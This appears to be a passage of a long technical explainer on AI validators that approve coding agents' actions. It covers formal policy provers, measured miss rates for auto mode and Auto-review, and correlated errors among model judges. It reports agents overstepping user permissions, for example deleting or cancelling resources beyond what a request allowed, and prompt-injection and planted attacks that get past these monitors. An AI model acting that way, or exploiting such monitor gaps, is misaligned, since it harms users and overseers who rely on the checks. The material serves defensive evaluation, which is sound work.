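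A new rule is harder to assess than it seems because permissions add up. The rule may look narrow, but an outside service connected to the agent may already give the agent related access. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a *policy prover* to address this, a program that uses formal logic to work out what a policy permits, including access through connected services. The operator sets a boundary, and the prover either establishes that the permissions stay within it or finds a specific action that goes beyond it.

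For example, if the boundary limited agents to editing documentation but a draft rule let them edit the entire project, the prover could return an edit to the program's source code as an action that violates the boundary. The reviewer would then not have to spot one misplaced wildcard in a long path.

NVIDIA presents the prover's findings as evidence for human and AI reviewers. A company could instead adopt escalation-only review, in which a clean result replaces the developer's approval and the developer sees only the drafts that failed. But a clean result doesn't show whether the agent needs the new permission, since a rule can stay inside the boundary and serve no purpose.

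Google has released a similar tool for the Common Expression Language. It translates a rule into logic and passes it to Z3, a program that searches for an input that would break a stated requirement. If the rule uses only operations that Z3 can model, the search covers every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the ones somebody thought of.

In one of Google's examples, a policy allows connections on ports 80 and 443 in production, the systems that serve real customers. An AI agent rewrites the rule more briefly and loses a pair of brackets:

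| Version | Rule |
|---|---|
| Original | `(is_prod && port == 80) \|\| (is_prod && port == 443)` |
| Rewritten | `is_prod && port == 80 \|\| port == 443` |

The two upright bars mean "or". Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the rewritten rule allows port 443 everywhere, including outside production. Tests that used only production requests would show no difference. The prover reports that the rules are not equivalent and gives a request that only the rewritten rule allows.

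Google claims that every violation the tool reports is real. The tool returns "inconclusive" when a result depends on a custom function it cannot interpret, so a policy that used such a function to decide what counts as a database might produce an inconclusive result. It also examines nested data only to a depth that the user sets. The prover checks the policy and the boundary as written, so it cannot detect that web-07 holds a database missing from the inventory.

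### When the policy is silent or wrong

The database rule does not cover copies of the data. An agent might propose making a storage folder public so that a partner can download a report, when the folder also holds last night's backup of the customer database. The proposal complies with the rule because it makes no database reachable, but it exposes the customers' data.

One remedy is to refuse whatever the policy does not expressly allow. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, denies access by default. That works well for network destinations, because an agent doing a defined task needs only a few. It causes more delay when applied to changes in general, because every kind of change that the policy's writers failed to foresee would have to wait for a person.

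A language model might detect that publishing a backup does the same harm as exposing the database. But if it rejects the proposal, it is enforcing a rule that nobody wrote, and another model may return a different verdict. Escalation seems better here because it lets the policy's owner decide whether to extend the policy.

A wrong policy is harder to notice, because the validator can apply it perfectly. In another of its examples, Google shows a policy for admitting software to production. The authors wanted *privileged* software, which has unusually broad control over the machine it runs on, to require approval or an administrator's request. The engine reads the conditions from the top and stops at the first match:

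1. If the software is privileged and bound for production, admit it.
2. If an administrator made the request or someone approved it, admit it.
3. Otherwise, refuse it.

The first condition lets in exactly the software the authors were worried about, before the engine looks for an approval. A validator that admits all privileged software therefore makes no errors when judged against this policy, but it misses every such violation of what the company wanted.

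Google's prover found the fault because somebody had separately written down a requirement that the policy deny any request with neither approval nor an administrator. The prover returned a counterexample, a privileged production request that had neither. If the requirement had been missing, or had misstated what the company needed, the proof would have succeeded and the policy would have stayed wrong. Like double-entry bookkeeping, stating the same intention twice in different forms exposes errors when the two versions disagree, but it misses a mistake that appears in both.

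A policy written in prose can also be wrong. For example, a company that sells access to a public weather database has good reason to break its own rule against publicly reachable databases. A model may infer this from the ticket and approve the change, but it could then wrongly infer a similar exception for customer records. Writing the exception into the policy would avoid relying on the model's inference, but human reviewers would have to keep such exceptions current.

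### When every change complies but the sequence does harm

A policy that works for each change on its own can still allow a harmful series of changes. For example, an agent proposes that web-07 forward database connections to db-03, and the validator passes the change because both machines are inside the company. Another agent then proposes opening web-07 to any address, and the validator passes that because web-07 is not a database. Once both changes are made, the public can reach db-03 through web-07.

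The validator can catch this pair fairly simply by working out what the whole network would look like after Tuesday's change and applying the rule to the result, since Monday's change is still visible. Other sequences leave no such trace. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that reads a company database and later emails an outsider. The agent may have permission for both, and the potential leak lies in their order. But reading changes nothing, so the system's state just before the email looks normal.

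Ordinary access control cannot express a rule against this, because it considers only who is acting and what type of action they want to take. Kaptein and colleagues propose a policy function with more inputs:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent, *P* is the path of steps it has completed in the task, and *s*\* is the action it proposes next. Σ is a ledger of relevant facts about all the company's agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Access control is the special case that ignores *P*, Σ and the contents of the action, and returns 0 for a permitted type of action and 1 for any other.

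The rule against leaks uses the sensitivity level assigned to each data source. The ledger records the highest level the agent has read, and if the agent then tries to send anything outside, the function divides that level by the maximum to get a score. An agent that has read level 3 data on a scale of 5 gets 0.6, and one that has read nothing sensitive gets 0. The validator needs only a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether a person has given approval, so it doesn't have to reread a path that may run to thousands of steps.

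Some rules need facts about more than one agent. Banks, for example, separate advisers who know about pending deals from traders who could profit from that knowledge. Suppose an adviser's agent reads the deal file and then tries to hand a task to a trading agent. Each agent has stayed within its own permissions, so a validator that tracked only one of them would find no violation. The shared ledger records that the first agent read the deal file, so a rule can block the handover.

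When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into one figure, the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give a 0.8 probability of at least one violation, which is correct only if the two violations are independent. If a single careless email would break both rules for the same reason, the true probability could be as low as 0.6, and the validator would raise too many alarms.

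Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework and report no experiments. Some of their example policies would also need stricter wording before use. One requires human approval before a high-risk agent acts outside the company, but an approval step anywhere in the path satisfies it. As worded, approving one email at nine o'clock would also clear a different email at noon. Tying each approval to the fingerprint of a particular proposal, as He and Yu do, would prevent this.

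A rule about sequences works only if somebody has foreseen the dangerous combination and labelled the data correctly. The validator also needs access to every step. An agent that can write and run its own code may take actions that are never recorded, and Kaptein and colleagues treat complete interception as an unproved assumption. A company that uses an outside supplier's agent and receives only its logs can detect a bad sequence afterwards but cannot stop it.

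A person who reviews the change at the last step faces the same difficulty. An engineer asked to approve the outgoing email sees a polite message to a known partner with a report attached. Unless the request also shows her what the agent read that morning, she has no more information than a validator that ignores the agent's earlier steps.

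## How often do validators miss violations, and how can that be measured?

Published miss rates for validators range from under 1 per cent to 81 per cent. Much of the difference comes from the choice of test cases, because a validator that catches nearly every blatant violation may still pass most of the borderline ones.

Anthropic has tested its own auto mode in Claude Code, and OpenAI has tested its own Auto-review in Codex. In both products, the validator replaces human approval for most actions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, also tested auto mode, working with Anthropic on a pilot that planted failures in real coding sessions (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode independently, using deliberately ambiguous requests (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared 24 models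 as validators of coding agents' actions, with no human reviewer.

| Who measured | Cases | Number | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Auto mode: real calls by employees | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Auto mode: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Auto mode: synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
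| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Auto-review: real actions that users had approved | unpublished | – | 0.9% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Auto-review: synthetic overeager actions | unpublished | 9.7% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Auto-review: synthetic prompt injections, three categories | unpublished | 0.7% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Auto-review: synthetic prompt injections, all categories | unpublished | 9.8% | – |
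| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Auto-review: MonitoringBench (hard), whole sessions | unpublished | 3.9% | – |
| Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic, August 2026 | Auto mode: planted attacks, before and after improvements | unpublished | 12%, then 7% | unpublished |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Auto mode: ambiguous requests, every change | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Auto mode: the same, only changes the classifier received | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
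| Beno, November 2026 | Jev 1.14 model: one-sentence rules | 1,108 | 10.7% per rule | 2.5% per rule |
| Beno, November 2026 | Jev 1.14 model: rules with examples | 1,108 | 1.8% per rule | 0.8% per rule |

OpenAI and Beno publish *recall*, the share of violations caught, so their miss rates in the table are 100 per cent minus recall. A *prompt injection* is a hostile instruction planted in text that the agent reads.

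### The companies' own figures

Anthropic gives separate figures for the two steps of auto mode's classifier. The fast first step missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions and flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls. The slower second step, which rechecks what the first has flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the miss rate to 17 per cent. It therefore produced 810 fewer false alarms per 10,000 ordinary calls, but let through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first step had caught. A company with enough staff to read the flagged actions might reasonably prefer the first step alone.

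The 52 overeager actions come from real sessions, which makes them more convincing than invented ones. But each was included because an employee had refused it or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may well be harder for the classifier to catch too.

The set is also small. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine misses. A common way to express the uncertainty is a 95 per cent Wilson interval, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. For an observed rate *p* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

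(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The classifier missed nine of 52 such actions, so its true miss rate could be roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 1,000 synthetic cases give a much narrower range, 4.4 to 7.3 per cent. Both ranges account only for chance in drawing the cases, not for differences between the test cases and what an operator's own agents do.

Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases behind their figures, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate such ranges for Auto-review. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Auto-review missed 0.7 per cent of prompt injections that aimed to run code, steal secrets or upload data, but 9.8 per cent once the test set also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses involved actions too minor to deny, and that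 researchers often agreed with Auto-review's decisions. If so, part of the 9.8 per cent comes from faulty labels in the test.

On MonitoringBench, a benchmark for systems that monitor agents, OpenAI checked whether Auto-review would reject at least one action in a session. A session could therefore count as a success even if Auto-review missed several violations in it. The false-alarm figure counts denials of actions that users had approved, but users sometimes approve commands without understanding them, so some of those denials may have been right.

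### AmPermBench and the 81 per cent

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine operations work. The tasks are deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. A typical request is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also holds similarly named jobs. The requests vary in how explicit they are, how many targets their wording could cover, and whether the targets are in a low-impact or high-impact area. For each request, Ji and colleagues listed exactly which targets the agent was allowed to touch.

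They then ran the requests in Claude Code with auto mode on and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond the user's permission. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent (95 per cent interval 73.8 to 87.4). It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable changes. The agent finished 32.8 per cent of whole tasks safely, compared with 29.7 per cent with no permission checks.

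The 115 misses have two causes. Some are failures of *coverage*, meaning that the validator never received the violation. Auto mode doesn't send edits inside the project folder to its classifier, and 93 of the 253 changes (36.8 per cent) were such edits. The other misses are failures of *judgement*, in which the validator received the violation and passed it.

| | Violations | Missed | Miss rate |
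|---|---|---|---|
| Never reached the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Reached the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

If *c* is the share of violations that never reach the validator and *j* is its miss rate on the rest, the overall miss rate is:

*m* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *j*

Here *c* is 0.36 and *j* is 0.70, which gives an overall miss rate of 81 per cent. A perfect classifier would still have left a miss rate of 36 per cent, because those violations were never sent to it. Sending it the file edits as well would have left a miss rate of about 70 per cent, if it judged them no better than it judged commands. A company that knows only the overall rate can't tell which problem to fix first.

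The test environment probably made the coverage problem look larger than it usually is. The project folder held files that recorded the jobs and stored objects, so editing a file had the same effect as running a command. The agent turned to those files when it couldn't find the usual command-line tool, and an agent with working tools would have less reason to edit them. However, in repositories like those Hossen examined, an ordinary file edit can itself be the consequential change.

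A validator can also miss violations when it checks too narrow a record. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) studies agents that edit the agreements under which organisations share data. Six of its test edits changed only how the data was classified. All six changed what the agreement authorised but left the policy's text unchanged, so a validator that checks only changes to the text would pass them all.

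In AmPermBench, judgement failures let through 94.4 per cent of violations when a request named a single target, compared with 77.6 per cent for the broadest requests. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to the scale of a command without establishing whether each target belongs to the user, though they warn that the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. In the high-impact areas, the classifier was more cautious but not much better at telling permitted changes from forbidden ones. Its miss rate fell from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent, while its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent.

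The language model Claude Opus labelled each change by comparing it with the list of permitted targets. A person rechecked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate to 79.6 per cent. That test is lenient, because the same rate of disagreement across all 253 changes would affect about 30 labels. Even if all 30 were acceptable changes wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76 per cent.

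### Why 17 per cent and 81 per cent can both be right

Anthropic's 17 per cent measures the classifier's judgement, so it should be compared with AmPermBench's 70 per cent. The remaining gap comes mostly from differences in the test cases. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, many presumably obvious enough for an employee to notice. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They say their result reflects a different workload and does not refute Anthropic's.

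A validator's measured miss rate can depend heavily on the mix of clear and borderline violations in the test. Suppose a validator misses 5 per cent of clear violations and 80 per cent of borderline ones. It would miss 17 per cent on a test with 84 clear violations and 16 borderline ones, but 80 per cent on a test with only borderline ones. An operator therefore needs to know how often its own agents face borderline cases, such as a request to "clean up my old jobs" on a shared system.

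Both studies also describe auto mode as it was in early 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the systems it protects, and Ji and colleagues haven't published a retest.

### Facts missing from the command

Some apparent failures of judgement happen because the validator lacks a decisive fact. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that removes temporary build files in one project but deletes the source code in another because of the second project's settings. A validator that reads only the command has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

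Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a requested command destroys a protected file, and gave each a *safe twin* with the same request and command but harmless code behind the command. They ran auto mode with substitute models for both the agent and the classifier, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's current model. With auto mode, 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked the command in 3.9 per cent of the safe twins.

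A stricter validator did no better at telling harmful cases from their twins. When Wu and colleagues gave the same classifier model the whole conversation and their own instructions, harm fell to 17.6 per cent, but the model blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins. In a test without the twins, the drop in harm would have looked like a large improvement.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment that it can restore afterwards, then gives the validator a short report of what changed. Harm fell to 7.8 per cent, and Caper blocked one twin in 102. These harm figures are not miss rates, because an agent may never propose the harmful command, or may find a safer route after a refusal. The method also works only for effects that the system can contain and reverse. To test the firewall rule in the earlier example, a company would need a realistic copy of its network.

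### Tests with deliberate attacks

After Apollo Research's first round of attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, auto mode now caught about half of the unshared attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. The fall from 12 to 7 per cent covers both the unshared and the shared attacks, so it partly measures performance on attacks Anthropic had been able to study.

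Neither company has published the number of attacks. If each round had 100 attacks, the two confidence intervals would be 7 to 20 per cent and 3 to 14 per cent, which overlap considerably. Neither company has published a false-alarm rate for the improved version either, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from blocking more actions of every kind. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7 per cent is not the miss rate on real traffic.

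Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Auto-review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

That comparison is weaker evidence about the validators than it seems. With Claude Code's permission checks switched off, only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded on average, so the Claude models resisted nearly all of them and auto mode had few left to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded. The fall to 5.83 per cent suggests that Codex's safeguards stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but full access also removes the sandbox, so the fall can't be attributed to Auto-review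 alone.

The test has other caveats. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to a web browser, which lacked the protections built into either company's browser tools. It tested the versions available on 17 July 2026, and OpenAI released a new Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attacks' designers had refined them against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made the test harder for Claude.

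Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that none of *n* independent attempts succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the upper limit on *p* at 95 per cent confidence, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. For 720 attempts the limit is 0.4 per cent. But ten runs of one scenario resemble each other, and if they always came out the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent attempts and the limit would be about 4 per cent.

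The rule also does not cover attacks outside the test. The programmer Willison (2026) reported on his blog that the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed one such attack in August 2026. By Rehberger's account, it works against auto mode 80 per cent of the time.

### Benchmarks of policy compliance

The tests so far mostly concern whether a user authorised an action. Beno's benchmark is closer to checking a change against a company's written policy. It contains 2,643 synthetic actions by coding agents and 28 rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. Many of the acceptable actions closely resemble violations, for example a trial run that deletes nothing. Most of the models tested are *decision models*, which return a probability for each rule and produce no text. Beno kept 1,108 actions sealed until the final test, which scored the models on 23 of the 28 rules.

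With one-sentence rules, the eight leading models caught 85 to 90 per cent of violations. Their false-alarm rates were 1.2 to 2.7 per cent per rule, but the models interrupted 12 to 32 per cent of harmless actions because a false alarm on any one rule interrupts the action. If 23 rules each had an independent false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, together they would flag about one harmless action in five. A policy with many rules therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate on each to avoid frequent interruptions.

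Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules reduced both missed violations and false alarms. For the model Jev 1.14, recall rose from 89.3 to 98.2 per cent, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6 to 4.8 per cent. Part of the gain came from the longer rules including boundaries that the labellers had used but the short rules had left out. The result is therefore weaker evidence of the models' judgement, but it is still useful for writing policies, because a company can write down its own boundaries in the same way.

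On 16 types of scenario that Beno added later, Jev's recall with the longer rules was 95.6 per cent, a little lower than before. Truncating long inputs was a more serious problem. Ten models caught every violation in a small group of very long actions, but only 65.2 per cent of them when Beno cut the text to its first 16 kilobytes. Beno's company sells a product of this kind, and language models wrote and labelled the cases, so an independent test on real actions would be stronger evidence. Beno has released the data and the rules, so others can at least check the labels.

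*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) scores validators more strictly. It uses 40 sets of four cases, in which the same operation may be permitted in one context and forbidden in another. A validator gets credit for a set only if all four verdicts are correct and usable. The best configuration got 34 of the 40 sets right, a direct review by a model got 22, a self-check from NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit got 11, and another configuration got none. A validator that always passed or always rejected would score zero, regardless of the split between permitted and forbidden cases.

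### How an operator could test its own validator

The company in the firewall example can't learn from published figures how often its validator will miss violations of its policy. It has to test the validator on proposed changes already known to comply with or violate that policy.

The key should state what counts as permission. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has a usable rule, under which a message that says only "go ahead" authorises what the agent has just proposed, from that point on. Silence does not authorise a change, and neither does the agent's belief that the user "clearly wanted" it.

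Even careful people disagree about some cases. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether 106 changes to office records were authorised, and they reached a clear majority on only 78. The answer key marked 58 of the changes as violations, but a majority of the volunteers judged six of them to be authorised. A validator that agreed with the volunteers would therefore appear to miss at least 10 per cent of violations. It is best to report disputed cases separately, and it makes sense to escalate them to a person.

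Language models can do much of the labelling if people check the labels on which separate passes disagree and a sample of the rest. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), two passes by Claude over 128 scenarios agreed on every question of authorisation but differed on 24 labels for harmful actions. An outside reviewer checked those 24 and 16 others, and confirmed the final labels for all 40. This saved most of the work, but the error rate among the agreed labels could still be as high as around one in six, because the reviewer checked only 16 of them.

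#### Planted violations

Once the company has a key, it can take real firewall proposals that its engineers approved and change one thing in each, such as removing the expiry date or pointing the rule at a machine that holds customer data. The unchanged originals serve as safe versions for comparison. The altered proposals should go through the same steps as real ones, with a dummy executor at the end so that nothing takes effect. If the testers send them straight to the validator, they will measure how well it judges proposals but not whether proposals reach it.

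When testers plant a violation, they must not also give the validator a reason to treat it as authorised. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode by instructing the agent to propose particular calls. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing orders, but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message, presumably because it took the message as authorisation. The company should also set aside some cases that nobody uses to adjust the policy or the validator, as Apollo did for its retest.

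The results need a separate rate for each kind of violation. These figures are invented:

| Kind of violation | Planted | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry date | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0–6% |
| Opening wider than the ticket needs | 30 | 3 | 10% | 3–26% |
| Opening to a machine with customer data | 10 | 5 | 50% | 24–76% |
| All | 100 | 8 | 8% | 4–15% |

The validator missed 8 per cent of violations overall, but half of the most damaging ones. If 90 per cent of real violations were missing expiry dates, 9 per cent were wide openings and 1 per cent involved customer data, the miss rate in service would be only 1.4 per cent, but the validator would still pass half of the openings to customer data. The miss rate for customer-data violations also has the widest interval, so the company should plant more of them, even though they are rare in practice. To show that the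 miss rate for one kind of violation is below 1 per cent, it would need about 300 planted cases of that kind with no misses.

#### Blind re-review

Planted cases contain only the violations that somebody thought of. To find others, an engineer can review a random sample of the proposals that the validator passed, mixed with some flagged ones. She should not know the verdicts, and including flagged proposals keeps her from assuming that everything passed.

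The engineer's reading can also be wrong. Anthropic found in a study of 1,053 paid testers that people miss planted violations. A second engineer who independently rereads the same sample will catch some of the first engineer's mistakes.

Random samples give only weak evidence of the miss rate when violations are rare. Over a year, the validator in the earlier invented example would catch 216 violations and pass about 11,200 proposals, including 24 violations. Suppose the engineer rereads a random 300 of the passed proposals and finds no violations, which would happen about half the time. By the rule of three, up to 1 per cent of the passed proposals could be violations. That would mean the validator missed 112 violations and caught 216, a miss rate of about a third, when the true rate is 10 per cent. She would learn more in the same hours by rereading a larger share of the high-risk changes,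 such as those that affect customer data.

The company needs to repeat both tests when it changes the model behind the validator. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score 2,904 coding sessions for severity on a scale of 1 to 10, and some models consistently gave harsher scores than others. If the company escalates everything that scores 6 or more, a new model could change both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, even though the policy and threshold stay the same.

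## Does a second agent give an independent opinion?

A second agent's opinion is usually only partly independent, because language models make many of the same mistakes. A validator is most likely to pass a violation when it would have made the same mistake itself. A company therefore needs to know the validator's miss rate on the violations its own proposer produces, because a test built from other violations can give a very different figure.

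### Slips and shared misreadings

The firewall policy forbids openings to machines that store customer data. Sometimes the proposer reads the policy correctly but makes a mistake in the proposal, such as naming the wrong server or leaving out the expiry date. At other times it misreads the policy. For example, it might take "customer data" to mean the customer database but not the web server's logs, which contain customers' email addresses. A validator that runs on a similar model may well read the phrase the same way and pass the proposal.

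Suppose 80 per cent of violations are slips, and the validator misses 5 per cent of them. The other 20 per cent come from a misreading that both agents share, and the validator misses 80 per cent of those.

| | Per 100 violations | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Shared misreadings | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The true miss rate is 20 per cent, but a test made only of slips would give a rate of 5 per cent. Engineers who plant violations can easily build such a test by accident, because they will think of slips, such as a removed expiry date, more readily than misreadings. The test would then leave out shared misreadings, which make up four in five of the violations that pass.

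A better proposer can raise the validator's miss rate. If a new model makes 20 slips where the old one made 80, and still makes the 20 misreadings, the validator misses 17 of the 40 violations. Its miss rate rises to 42.5 per cent, although slightly fewer violations get through than before.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for fixed tests of computer code. A larger share of faulty programs passed the tests when a more capable model had written them. With checkers that return a score, the effect disappeared once the pass mark was reset for each model so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed. The paper concludes that a checker needs to be measured again whenever the generating model changes. A company should therefore retest its validator when it upgrades the proposer, even if the validator stays the same.

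### How much does a second check add?

Write *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the miss rates of two checks on the same set of violations. If the checks fail independently, they both miss a share *m*₁ × *m*₂. In general, the share that both miss is:

*m*₁*m*₂ + φ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two checks' misses. Each check has a column with a 1 for every violation it misses and a 0 for every one it catches, and φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns. It is 0 if the misses coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same violations. The square root in the formula is the product of the columns' standard deviations, so the last term is the covariance of the two columns, which is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds *m*₁*m*₂.

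For miss rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the square root is 0.12:

| φ | Both checks miss | Share of the better check's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 56% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 100% |

Even a φ of 0.3 nearly triples the joint miss rate. The joint rate cannot exceed the better check's miss rate of 10 per cent. The same formula applies when a person does one of the checks.

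Two validators can have correlated misses even if they never communicate. Suppose a company adds a second validator that also misses 5 per cent of slips and 80 per cent of misreadings, and the two fail independently within each kind. Both then miss 0.25 per cent of slips and 64 per cent of misreadings, or 13 per cent of all violations. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give 4 per cent. The correlation (φ = 0.56) arises only because misreadings are harder than slips for both validators to catch.

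A company can estimate φ by running two validators on the same set of violations, but the set needs to be large. If both validators miss the same 6 violations out of 100, the true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 per cent. If their individual miss rates are 10 and 20 per cent, that range includes everything from near independence to complete overlap.

### Programs written separately

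Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each result. This assumes that different teams make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986, in an experiment described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and did not communicate. On a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a small number of mistakes caused most of the shared failures.

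Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the entry test. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometric error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which is more like an agent misreading a policy.

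Using a different agent helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that both had failures, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent product (65 per cent) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different products (55 per cent).

Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and voting easily removes errors that only one program makes. The worst trios failed on 419 inputs, presumably those affected by the shared geometric error.

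Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24 per cent for programs from a single model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allowed. Giving the models different instructions made almost no difference, so rewording a validator's prompt probably won't make it much more independent.

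Both experiments measured mistakes in writing code. A validator checks a finished proposal, which may be easier than writing one, so studies of models as judges are more relevant.

### Models that accept each other's mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public ranking run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

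These percentages are not values of φ, because they do not show how often both models were wrong. They do explain how a judge accepts a wrong answer. When Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and marked the others against its answers, any mistake a model shared with the judge was marked correct. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

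The tendency of a model to favour its own output as a judge is called *self-preference*. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that it extends to other models that make similar mistakes. They measured similarity as:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and higher when they share mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the researchers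 found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

The models in those two studies are now old, and newer results point in both directions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a decision model of the kind Beno tested on marking work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors, and the correlation remained when the researchers switched to each company's more capable models. The cause might be shared training, unstated conventions in the criteria or overly literal reading, but the researchers could not tell which from the data. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* estimates correlations of 0.67 to 0.96 between models' failures on mathematics and programming problems. These correlations are calculated on an underlying scale of difficulty, which usually gives higher values than φ would for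 the same data.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap between the errors of three recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The average overlap was 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was often too strict on the coding tasks and treated optional conditions as requirements.

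Even that overlap may be higher than chance would produce. Suppose overlap is the number of errors both models make, divided by the number that at least one makes. Two independent judges that were each wrong on 20 per cent of cases would have an overlap of 11 per cent. At those error rates, an overlap of 20.6 per cent would mean a correlation between their errors (φ) of about 0.18. The errors include false alarms, so the figures do not show how often both models would miss the same violation.

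### Agents that review agents' code

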